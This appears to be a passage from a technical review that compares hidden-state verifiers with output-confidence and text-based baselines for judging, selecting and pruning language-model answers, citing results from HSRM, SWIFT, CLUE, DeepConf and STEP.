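Li and colleagues tested the correctness of answers directly, against a much richer baseline. The baseline combines the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a set of confidence signals that includes token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. One of their two cybersecurity tasks is multiple choice. In the other, open recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. An open-recall answer is wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist.

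| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Hidden states alone appear far more accurate on open recall, but they add the least to the baseline there. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which leaves very little room for improvement. The test may overstate the baseline's performance, because the same identifiers could appear in training and test data, and a classifier could learn which ones are fake.

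Hidden states improved multiple-choice results for Llama by 0.0596, but the gain shrank to 0.0387 when Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, because Llama tends to explain its choice and the explanation contains clues. Qwen usually returns just a letter, and its gain hardly changed. When the confidence signals were removed from both the baseline and the combined detector, the gain from hidden states rose even though the combined detector got worse, so a large gain can simply reflect a poor baseline.

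Even the gain of 0.0387 might not help to choose between attempts at the same question. The multiple-choice data have only one response per question, and the gain may arise because hidden states predict a question's difficulty better than the word counts the baseline takes from the prompt.

### Ranking answers to the same question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by comparing only answers to the same question, and it provides the best evidence in favour of hidden states. The study used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. It sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and added the correct answer if it was missing. Its measure is the within-problem AUROC, except that ties count as failures.

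One experiment compared a linear probe on the hidden states with three scores taken from the model's output. Two were based on the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" in Kadavath and colleagues' self-check. The probe did best in all twelve combinations of model and question type, and P(True) always came second.

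The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, with Mistral-7B at 48%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, the gap was 12.5%.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". P(True) ranked the right answer above the wrong one in five of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

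The probe had the advantage of training on labelled answers, while the output scores had no training. A trained combination of output signals might have narrowed the gap. Memorised facts are unlikely to explain the gap, because the people and things in the training questions didn't appear in the test questions.

The probe's better ranking improved answer selection only modestly. When the probe picked from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for majority voting and 22.3% for taking the most probable answer. Oracle accuracy was 44.3%. Again, a larger advantage in ranking did not guarantee a larger gain in choosing answers. The probe beat the most probable answer by only 0.5 points on Gemma (23.7% against 23.2%), where the ranking gap was largest, and by 1.8 points on Llama, where it was smallest.

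### A correct verdict that never reaches the answer

Villuri and colleagues examined a case where a model's hidden states separate valid from invalid conclusions clearly better than its answers do, and traced where the information gets lost. The model reads a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, then replies YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and the other half contain a single edit that makes them invalid. The reply is one word, so its length and style provide no clues.

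Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times when asked whether a conclusion was valid. A linear probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures that weren't in the probe's training data. The margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. Valid conclusions generally had higher margins, but the model always answered YES because every margin was above zero. Raising the cut-off from zero to a single value fitted on other argument structures increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

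| Model | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage almost disappeared for the two larger models, although it was still statistically detectable. A probe also gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged.

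Part of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. With the premises removed, a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817. The researchers therefore built a second task where plausibility didn't help. The model read a description of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether the ant ended up at a given position. On short routes, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On longer routes, which the model mostly couldn't follow, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The probe's advantage was therefore largest when the model could partly do the task but its output barely reflected that ability.

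### Why the results differ

These studies disagree largely because their baselines differ in strength. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions as a direction, and scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. On multiple-choice science questions, this beat the model's output probabilities by up to 32 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the margin was 38 to 52 points.

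The output baseline scored the text of each option separately, without listing all the options in one prompt. It got only 35% to 48% of the four-option science questions right. The main results include no baseline that lists the options together and reads the probability of each option's letter, so part of the direction's lead may come from a weak comparison.

Output baselines can also fail because of a coding choice. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined P(True) in a widely available software library. The library measures the probability of "True" at a point where the model usually writes something else, such as the letter of an answer. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting AUROC was 0.423 on multiple-choice exam questions and 0.185 on trivia, both worse than chance, so almost any probe would look good in comparison. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) was their best output score throughout, so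 it doesn't seem to have this fault.

How much a probe adds to text features depends on the task, because errors are easier to see in some tasks than in others. Text features can detect a made-up identifier or a half-finished sentence, so a probe adds little. A single-letter answer shows almost no sign of being wrong, and in Li and colleagues' tests the gain was about 15 times as large on multiple choice as on open recall.

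How much hidden states add also depends on how much of what they encode already shows in the model's output. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the YES–NO margin contained nearly everything the probe could find, while Gemma's output scores left out much of what it encoded about facts. Sometimes the hidden states and the output may both lack information about correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing to answer is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it, whereas being correct depends on the outside world. In its tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

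Even a simple verifier that reads only the text can use a finished reasoning trace's thousands of words, visible checks and reversals, and stated answer. This is consistent with the small gain that Subhnil and colleagues found from hidden states. Hidden states can add more early on, when there is little text and no answer yet. Kirin tested this on logic questions after 48 tokens of reasoning, with a baseline that already included token probabilities and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. That baseline is hard to beat because the end-of-prompt state covers much of what the model encodes about difficulty. Adding the later hidden states raised AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758. They also beat a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the first 48 tokens by 0.118, but across questions they did not beat every method that reads only the text.

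## Experiments that choose among finished answers

In a selection experiment, a hidden-state verifier scores several finished traces for the same problem, and the researchers count how often the chosen answer is right. A score that reflects only the problem's difficulty can't help with this choice, so a reliable gain over the average single sample means the score contains some information about the attempt. Majority voting over the same traces might still choose the right answer more often, so it matters which baselines a study includes.

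### A verifier trained to rank attempts at one problem

Li and Zhu designed HSRM specifically for best-of-N. It splits each solution into steps at typical breaks, such as a blank line or a full stop followed by a new line. It keeps the last layer's hidden state at the token just before each break and at the final token. A solution becomes a sequence of at most 100 vectors, each of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.

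A linear map shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer then processes the sequence, so the result for one step can depend on the others. HSRM averages over the steps and converts the average into a single score. The verifier has 2 to 3.5 million parameters.

The training loss compares traces only with other traces for the same problem. If P is the set of correct traces for a problem, Q the set of incorrect ones, and s_i the score of trace i, then

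loss = (1 / (|P| × |Q|)) × Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over all i in P and j in Q

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum when the correct trace scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Two correct traces are never paired, so the loss doesn't rank them against each other. The loss depends only on the difference s_i − s_j, so adding the same amount to every score on a problem doesn't change it. Unlike a probe trained to label each trace separately, HSRM therefore can't reduce its loss just by recognising easy problems.

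Li and Zhu tested whether the ranking loss matters by training the same network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for separate labels. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the ranking loss raised within-problem AUROC from 0.687 to 0.718 and best-of-8 accuracy from 83.9% to 85.9%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised AUROC from 0.587 to 0.620, but accuracy was nearly the same (66.6% and 66.9%). Both tests used traces from Qwen3-1.7B.

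The main experiments used four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. HSRM learned from 64 attempts at each training problem and chose among eight attempts at each test problem. Training used 500 problems for GSM8K, 150 each for MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and only 20 for AIME.

The main baseline was EORM, a verifier with about 55 million parameters that reads the text of a solution and also learns by ranking pairs. HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With three Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500, HSRM beat EORM in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points.

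Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a text-based process reward model (PRM) with about 7.6 billion parameters, did about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on the three harder datasets, especially AIME. This isn't a clean test of hidden states against text, because the PRM is thousands of times larger and had far more mathematical training, while HSRM had 20 AIME problems to learn from. More data might narrow the gap, since going from 25 to 500 training problems on GSM8K raised HSRM's within-problem AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716.

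### What HSRM gets from the hidden states

To find out which inputs matter, Li and Zhu trained versions of the verifier on different parts of the same GSM8K traces from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Last layer, final token only | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Last layer, every step | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Top four layers, every step | 86.9% | 0.724 |
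| Text plus top four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

The text-only verifier scores close to chance, but its encoder started from random weights and was trained only on solutions to 500 problems. The hidden states came from a model that had already learned language and mathematics from an enormous amount of text. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states are a convenient input for a tiny verifier trained on little data, but not that the text lacks the same information. A pretrained text model of modest size, fine-tuned on the same traces, would have been a better control.

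The text-only verifier has an AUROC of 0.519, so it chooses almost at random, and the 82.2% accuracy of its chosen answers is probably close to that of a single sample. HSRM's gain over a single sample would then be about four points.

A verifier can get most of that gain from the final token's vector alone. Reading every step added 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Replacing the transformer with a simple average of features from each step also made little difference to accuracy.

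The signal was weaker on harder problems. Across the four Qwen3 models, HSRM's within-problem AUROC was between 0.638 and 0.682 on GSM8K, but between 0.537 and 0.597 on MATH-500. The largest model had the lowest value, 0.537.

When the models used their thinking mode, in which they write a long deliberation followed by a separate answer, HSRM ranked traces better if it read only the answer. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, its within-problem AUROC was 0.672 when it read the full trace and 0.884 when it read only the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same change raised it from 0.669 to 0.736. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of the deliberation may reflect wrong ideas that the model later corrects. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that output certainty is most informative about an individual response near its end.

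Yet for Qwen3-4B, the big improvement in AUROC raised best-of-8 accuracy only from 86.3% to 87.0%. If a model solves most problems on nearly every attempt, few problems have both right and wrong traces, so even a much better ranking changes few choices.

### A linear score against large reward models

HSRM's main competitor was a fairly small text verifier. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, compared an even simpler hidden-state verifier with text-based reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their method, SWIFT, reads every token at every layer. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, and a linear map turns this vector into two numbers. One is a reward r_t. The other, after a sigmoid function squeezes it to between 0 and 1, is a weight g_t. The trace's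 score is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The weights let SWIFT focus on the tokens that best indicate correctness. Dividing by the sum of the weights stops a trace from scoring higher just because it is longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as the reward models.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight traces for each of 6,000 problems per dataset and tested it on 500 others. These are the best-of-64 results on MATH:

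| Model writing the solutions | Single sample | Best of six reward models | Fine-tuned reward model | SWIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 48.8% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 62.8% |

SWIFT gains 12 to 15 points over a single sample. Its lead over the best reward model varies much more, from 9.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.2 for Ministral-8B.

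SWIFT had a clear advantage over the six reward models because it had trained on solutions by the same model it was judging. Guo and colleagues also trained one of the six, EurusRM-7B, further on the problems and solutions used in their experiments, and the fine-tuned column shows the results. On GSM8K, its accuracy, averaged over the three models and over best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, rose from 84.8% to 88.4%, almost level with SWIFT's 89.0%. Training on these solutions therefore seems to explain most of SWIFT's lead over EurusRM-7B on GSM8K.

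On MATH, however, the fine-tuning barely changed the average (51.0% before and 51.1% after), while SWIFT reached 57.5%. Either the hidden states held information that the text model couldn't easily learn from the same data, or the fine-tuning didn't work well on MATH.

SWIFT beat large reward models, while HSRM failed to beat one on MATH-500. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the PRM that stayed ahead of HSRM was not among SWIFT's six competitors, and SWIFT had 40 times as many training problems as HSRM. Neither study can show whether hidden states are generally better than text for choosing answers, because the result depends on which text verifier they are compared with and how much data each side gets.

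### The missing majority vote

Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with low-compute ways of choosing a trace, including the highest total or average token log-probability, the lowest average entropy (a measure of uncertainty about the next token), the fewest steps and the shortest response. They did not include majority voting in this comparison, and Guo and colleagues did not compare it with SWIFT on MATH or GSM8K.

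HSRM beat the low-compute scores in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in two. Its average lead was 0.6 percentage points, and its largest was 2.4. The comparison favors the low-compute scores, because Li and Zhu used whichever one did best in each combination. Nobody could make that choice in advance, and a single fixed rule would have done worse.

HSRM's four GSM8K results in this comparison are labelled best-of-8, but they are identical to the best-of-64 results that Li and Zhu report in another table. If the best-of-8 results in that other table are correct, HSRM falls behind the best low-compute score for two of the four models on GSM8K, and its overall record becomes ten wins, two ties and four losses. Its results for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 also vary between tables, from about 67% to 77%, so comparisons across tables are risky.

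The absence of majority voting matters more, because voting uses the agreement between traces, which best-of-N ignores. A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the verifier's scores for right and wrong traces follow normal distributions with the same spread. With eight traces:

| Method | Chance of returning the right answer |
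| --- | --- |
| One random trace | 40% |
| Best-of-8, within-problem AUROC 0.6 | about 52% |
| Best-of-8, within-problem AUROC 0.7 | about 65% |
| Majority vote, wrong traces spread evenly over six answers | about 71% |
| Majority vote, wrong traces all give the same answer | about 29% |

A verifier with an AUROC of 0.7 improves on a random choice by 25 points. It still loses to majority voting, which needs no verifier, when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it wins easily when they agree. The results for HSRM and SWIFT don't show which case was more common in their tests, so a gain over a single sample, even one as large as SWIFT's, is weak evidence that a verifier is worth using.

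Earlier results are a reason for caution. Yuan and colleagues' probe did clearly worse than majority voting, and Gekhman and colleagues' probe did only slightly better than majority voting.

### CLUE: comparing a trace with past successes and failures

CLUE provides a more direct test, because its results include majority voting over the same 64 traces. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, describe it as a way to verify answers without training a classifier. It works on reasoning models, which mark where their reasoning starts and ends. CLUE records the hidden states of all L layers at both points and takes the difference:

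Δh = h_end − h_start

To prepare CLUE, the researchers collect traces with known outcomes and average Δh over the correct ones, which gives a success centroid, V_succ. Averaging over the incorrect ones gives a failure centroid, V_fail. CLUE then measures how far a new trace is from each centroid, averaging the distance over the layers:

d(Δh, V) = (1/L) × Σ ‖Δh_ℓ − V_ℓ‖, summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

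Here ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. CLUE judges a trace to be correct if it is closer to V_succ than to V_fail. To select an answer, it ranks the 64 traces using these distances, and can then return the top trace (best-of-64) or take a majority vote among the top 4, 8 or 16.

CLUE is closer to an ordinary probe than it may appear. With a single layer, the difference between the two squared distances is

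‖Δh − V_fail‖² − ‖Δh − V_succ‖² = 2Δh · (V_succ − V_fail) + constant

This is a linear score whose weights are the difference between the two averages, much like the direction that Armstrong and colleagues used. Averaging distances over many layers makes the rule slightly different.

Subtracting h_start also does less than one might expect when choosing between attempts, because all attempts at a problem begin from the same prompt and share the same h_start. Any difference between their Δh values comes from the end of the reasoning. Unlike HSRM's loss, CLUE's centroids mix traces from many problems, so part of the difference between the centroids may reflect problem difficulty.

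The headline result is a rise from 56.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024 for Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The first figure is majority voting over all 64 traces, and the second is a vote among CLUE's top 16. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to four more problems solved. The full results, from the first version of the study in 2025, are easier to interpret as numbers of problems:

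| Model and AIME year | Single sample, average | Majority of 64 | CLUE's top trace | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 13.5 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 23.8 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 22.6 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-8B, 2024 | 26.1 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
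| DeepSeek-8B, 2025 | 22.7 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Total out of 180 | 119 | 128 | 132 | 137 | 151 |

The vote among the top 16 solved nine more problems than the ordinary majority vote, and six of those nine came from Nemotron-1.5B. The two stronger models' combined score rose from 100 to 103 out of 120, which could easily be chance.

Best-of-64, which picks the trace CLUE scores highest, did worse than a vote among the top traces. For the stronger models, CLUE's top trace was right on 100 problems, the same number as majority voting. CLUE therefore seems more useful for discarding bad traces before a vote than for picking a single winner. This fits the calculation above, since a vote among the top traces uses both the scores and the agreement between answers. On GPQA, where CLUE had no examples from the same subject, its top trace was less accurate than majority voting for both stronger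 models.

The number of traces kept also affects the results. On the 2024 problems, Polaris-4B solved 25 with a vote among the top 4 traces and 24 with the top 16. On the 2025 problems, it solved 23 with the top 4 and 25 with the top 16. Choosing the number after seeing the answers would make CLUE look slightly better than it is.

The study also tested DeepConf, a method based on the probabilities a model gives its own tokens. For DeepSeek-8B, DeepConf solved 28 and 26 problems, the same as the vote among CLUE's top 16. For the other two models, it never beat majority voting, and it solved two fewer of the 2025 problems for each. Hidden states therefore had an advantage over output confidence for the weaker models but not for the strongest one. This resembles Villuri and colleagues' YES–NO test, in which the probe's lead over the output margin nearly disappeared in larger models.

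How a model was trained may matter as well as its size. In a separate test on AIME 2024, CLUE used each model's own hidden states to rank traces from Deepseek-7B and Qwen3-4B, which were trained to imitate worked solutions. A vote among the 16 top-ranked traces barely matched ordinary majority voting or fell below it. CLUE did better with Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, which had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The researchers think reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly inside the model, because imitation training includes no examples of wrong answers, but four models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish this.

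The 2026 version, published at ACL, a major language technology conference, repeats the main figures of 56.7% and 70.0%, but its summary is more cautious. The first version's summary claimed that CLUE matched or exceeded confidence-based methods. The later one says the gains are particularly strong for smaller or less-calibrated models, a claim that fits the AIME results better.

### The distance to oracle accuracy

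Even the best of these verifiers leave many correct answers unused. In the AIME tests, majority voting missed 23 problems for which at least one of the 64 traces was correct. Voting among only CLUE's 16 top-ranked traces solved a net nine more problems than majority voting.

HSRM's results with Llama models leave larger gaps, although it chose from only eight traces:

| Dataset and model | EORM (text) | HSRM | Oracle |
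| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 43.4% | 47.9% | 76.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% |

On MATH-500, HSRM scores 28 to 31 points below the oracle, a gap six to nine times as large as its lead over EORM. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one correct solution for 87.1% of the problems, but HSRM picked a correct one for only 56.8%.

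Some of this gap would be very hard to close. When only one trace is right, picking it out requires a much better ranking than beating a random choice does. If one trace in 64 is correct and the verifier's within-problem AUROC is 0.9, about six wrong traces will score above it on average. A majority vote is unlikely to help either, because the right answer has only one vote. Oracle accuracy also includes lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, where 64 random picks from four options would almost always include the right one. A verifier that detects signs of sound reasoning would not be expected to favour a trace that reached the right answer by luck.

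## Experiments that stop or prune reasoning while it runs

A verifier that stops or prunes reasoning has less evidence than one that chooses among finished answers, because it must judge a trace before the end, where the evidence is strongest. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer in a trace would be right. Its accuracy was 79% at the point where the answer appeared, 69% halfway to that point, and 65% a tenth of the way.

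Pruning is also irreversible, because a pruned trace never reaches the vote. Most systems repeat the decision many times as the text grows, so even a small error rate per decision can remove many good traces.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a system checks every trace ten times, and each check wrongly cuts 5% of the correct traces still running. If the checks are independent, the share of correct traces that reach the end is

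0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If a run has ten checks and each wrongly cuts 5% of the correct traces that reach it, about 40% of the correct traces are lost. To keep 95% of them, each check could wrongly cut only about 0.5%.

Real checks are not independent, because each one covers mostly the same text as the one before. Some systems also average the score over all steps so far, which makes it change slowly. If the average is 0.60 after 100 steps and the next step scores 0.90, the average rises only to 0.603. A trace that passes one check will therefore usually pass the next. In the extreme case, the same 5% of correct traces fall below the cut-off every time, and 95% survive all ten checks.

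Designers can't calculate the real loss from the error rate of a single check, because the loss depends on how the scores are correlated. *E-valuator* (2025) treats the whole series of scores as one statistical test and sets the threshold to control the false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that the system flags as failures.

Majority voting can still pick the right answer after pruning removes some correct traces. Suppose 30 of 64 traces give the right answer and 20 give the most common wrong one. If pruning removes 12 of the 30, the right answer still wins as long as pruning also removes at least three of the 20. But cutting half the traces at random would also often leave the winning answer unchanged, so a pruner can match the accuracy of majority voting over all the traces even if its score is worthless. Showing that the score is useful therefore requires a comparison with random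 pruning.

### Stopping at an answer that looks right

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop single traces early. To train it, they split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a new line of reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then found the intermediate answer in each stretch and compared it with the known answer. Because each intermediate answer gets its own label, the training data is cleaner than in studies that label every step by the final outcome.

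The stopping rule needs a well-calibrated score. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the average calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. It was 0.03 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the combination used in the stopping experiment.

The rule ends the trace at the first intermediate answer that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, it saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping, a difference of two problems in 500. A threshold of 0.90 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold on the test problems themselves, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

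Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with a rule that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At a threshold of 0.80, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, while the fixed rule reached about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. But the fixed rule is a weak baseline because it treats easy and hard problems alike. A score that reflects only difficulty could do better by stopping at the first answer on easy problems and letting the model continue on hard ones. Another simple rule would stop once the model has reached the same answer twice. The researchers tested neither alternative, so the saving is real but may not require a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones.

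Repeated checks carry the opposite risk here, that of accepting a wrong answer. The model produced about seven intermediate answers per MATH problem, and each wrong one is another chance to stop too soon. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, which limits this risk. On harder problems, where most early answers are wrong, the same threshold could lead to more stops on wrong answers.

### Pruning by output confidence or similarity

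Two methods that don't use hidden states serve as the usual baselines for pruning. One is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, based on the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. If p_1 to p_k are the probabilities of the k likeliest tokens, then

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p_j

Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the log probabilities of the others are then very negative. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

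DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It first runs 16 traces to the end and records the lowest window average in each. The stricter version sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces would pass, then ends any later trace as soon as its window average drops below that threshold. If later traces resemble the first 16, about nine in ten will be cut. DeepConf chooses the answer by a confidence-weighted vote among the surviving traces, and stops sampling early if they agree strongly enough.

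Fu and colleagues report saving up to 84.7% of tokens, with accuracy at least as good as majority voting. But heavy filtering can lower accuracy. In a test on finished traces from HMMT 2025, a student maths tournament, they kept only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence near their end. This raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, from 92.9% to 88.9%.

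DeepConf's score may also be a proxy for length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace has more chances to hit a low point, whether or not its reasoning is worse. On MATH-500, DeepConf's score had a within-problem AUROC of 0.585, while ranking traces from shortest to longest reached 0.715. On GSM8K the two were about equal. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length explained, the score was at chance on both sets. No confidence rule for stopping traces early did better than sampling fewer traces with the same compute.

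Mallappa tested only one small model. Majority voting on the MATH-500 problems already reached 92.0%, and oracle accuracy was 92.5%, so pruning could hardly have raised accuracy. DeepConf might do better on harder problems, but its score is linked to length, which is a reason to include length as a baseline in any pruning experiment.

The other baseline, *Slim-SC* (2025), compares the text of the traces and removes any that closely resemble another, treating them as redundant. It reports cutting latency (the time until the final answer) by up to 45% without losing accuracy.

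### STEP: cutting the weakest trace when memory fills

*Hidden States as Early Signals*, by Liang and colleagues, describes STEP, a system that prunes reasoning using a score computed from hidden states. To train the scorer, they sampled 64 solutions to each problem in a set of HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023, then picked 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces. Every step gets the same label as its trace, so a sound step in an incorrect trace is labeled incorrect even if the model goes wrong thousands of tokens later.

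The scorer is a two-layer network that reduces the hidden state at each paragraph break to 512 numbers and turns those into a score. A trace's score is the average over its steps so far:

trace score = (1/n) × Σ (score of step i), summed over the n steps written so far

STEP prunes a trace each time the graphics processor's memory fills up. The model stores results for every token it has written, in what is known as the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. With 64 long traces running at once, these caches fill the memory. Standard software then suspends some traces and rebuilds their caches later, whereas STEP ends the trace with the lowest average score and frees its memory. The number of traces it cuts depends on the available memory and the length of the traces, so it can cut traces even when all of them are going well. STEP then chooses the answer by a weighted vote among the remaining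 traces.

Liang and colleagues tested STEP with 64 traces per problem. Each cell gives accuracy and the average time per problem in seconds:

| Model and test | Majority voting | Slim-SC | DeepConf | STEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7%, 1,430 s | 86.7%, 767 s | 90.0%, 933 s | 88.3%, 675 s |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 57.9%, 2,055 s | 57.9%, 937 s | 62.5%, 1,313 s | 64.2%, 856 s |
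| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 68.1%, 252 s | 64.9%, 236 s | 67.6%, 257 s | 68.5%, 223 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3%, 2,259 s | 83.3%, 1,960 s | 81.7%, 1,475 s | 85.0%, 891 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 62.9%, 2,891 s | 62.1%, 2,589 s | 64.2%, 1,666 s | 66.3%, 1,061 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 67.1%, 484 s | 66.2%, 424 s | 68.7%, 409 s | 68.2%, 378 s |
| Phi-4 (14B), AIME 2025 | 86.7%, 1,687 s | 85.0%, 1,354 s | 85.8%, 1,165 s | 87.5%, 519 s |
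| Phi-4 (14B), HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 65.9%, 2,467 s | 64.6%, 1,804 s | 66.3%, 1,647 s | 67.1%, 637 s |
| Phi-4 (14B), GPQA | 76.3%, 1,081 s | 72.3%, 655 s | 74.8%, 1,285 s | 76.7%, 445 s |

With two further tests, on code and logic, the comparison covered 15 combinations of model and test. STEP was faster than the other three methods in all 15. It was also more accurate than majority voting in all 15, by a median of 1.5 points and a maximum of 6.3. DeepConf was more accurate than STEP in two combinations, Qwen3-4B on AIME and DeepSeek-8B on GPQA, and generated fewer tokens than STEP in 13.

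Many of these differences are small. On AIME's 30 problems, a 1.7-point lead is half a problem per run. The consistency across combinations is better evidence than any single result.

### Where STEP's gains come from

Most of the time STEP saves comes from managing memory. When Liang and colleagues timed DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, majority voting spent 1,256 seconds writing traces and 1,526 seconds waiting for memory, while STEP spent 1,024 seconds writing and none waiting. Eliminating the wait therefore accounts for 87% of the time saved. Any rule that ends a trace whenever memory fills would also eliminate the wait, even one that picks the trace at random.

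STEP saves less time when memory is less of a problem. With Qwen3-4B, it cut the time by 53% on AIME but by only 12% on GPQA, where traces are much shorter.

To test the score on its own, Liang and colleagues let all 64 traces finish and compared ways of weighting the vote. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the text-based model that HSRM failed to beat on harder problems. The last column shows the accuracy of the full system with pruning:

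| Model and test | Plain majority | Weighted by PRM | Weighted by STEP's score | STEP with pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 68.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
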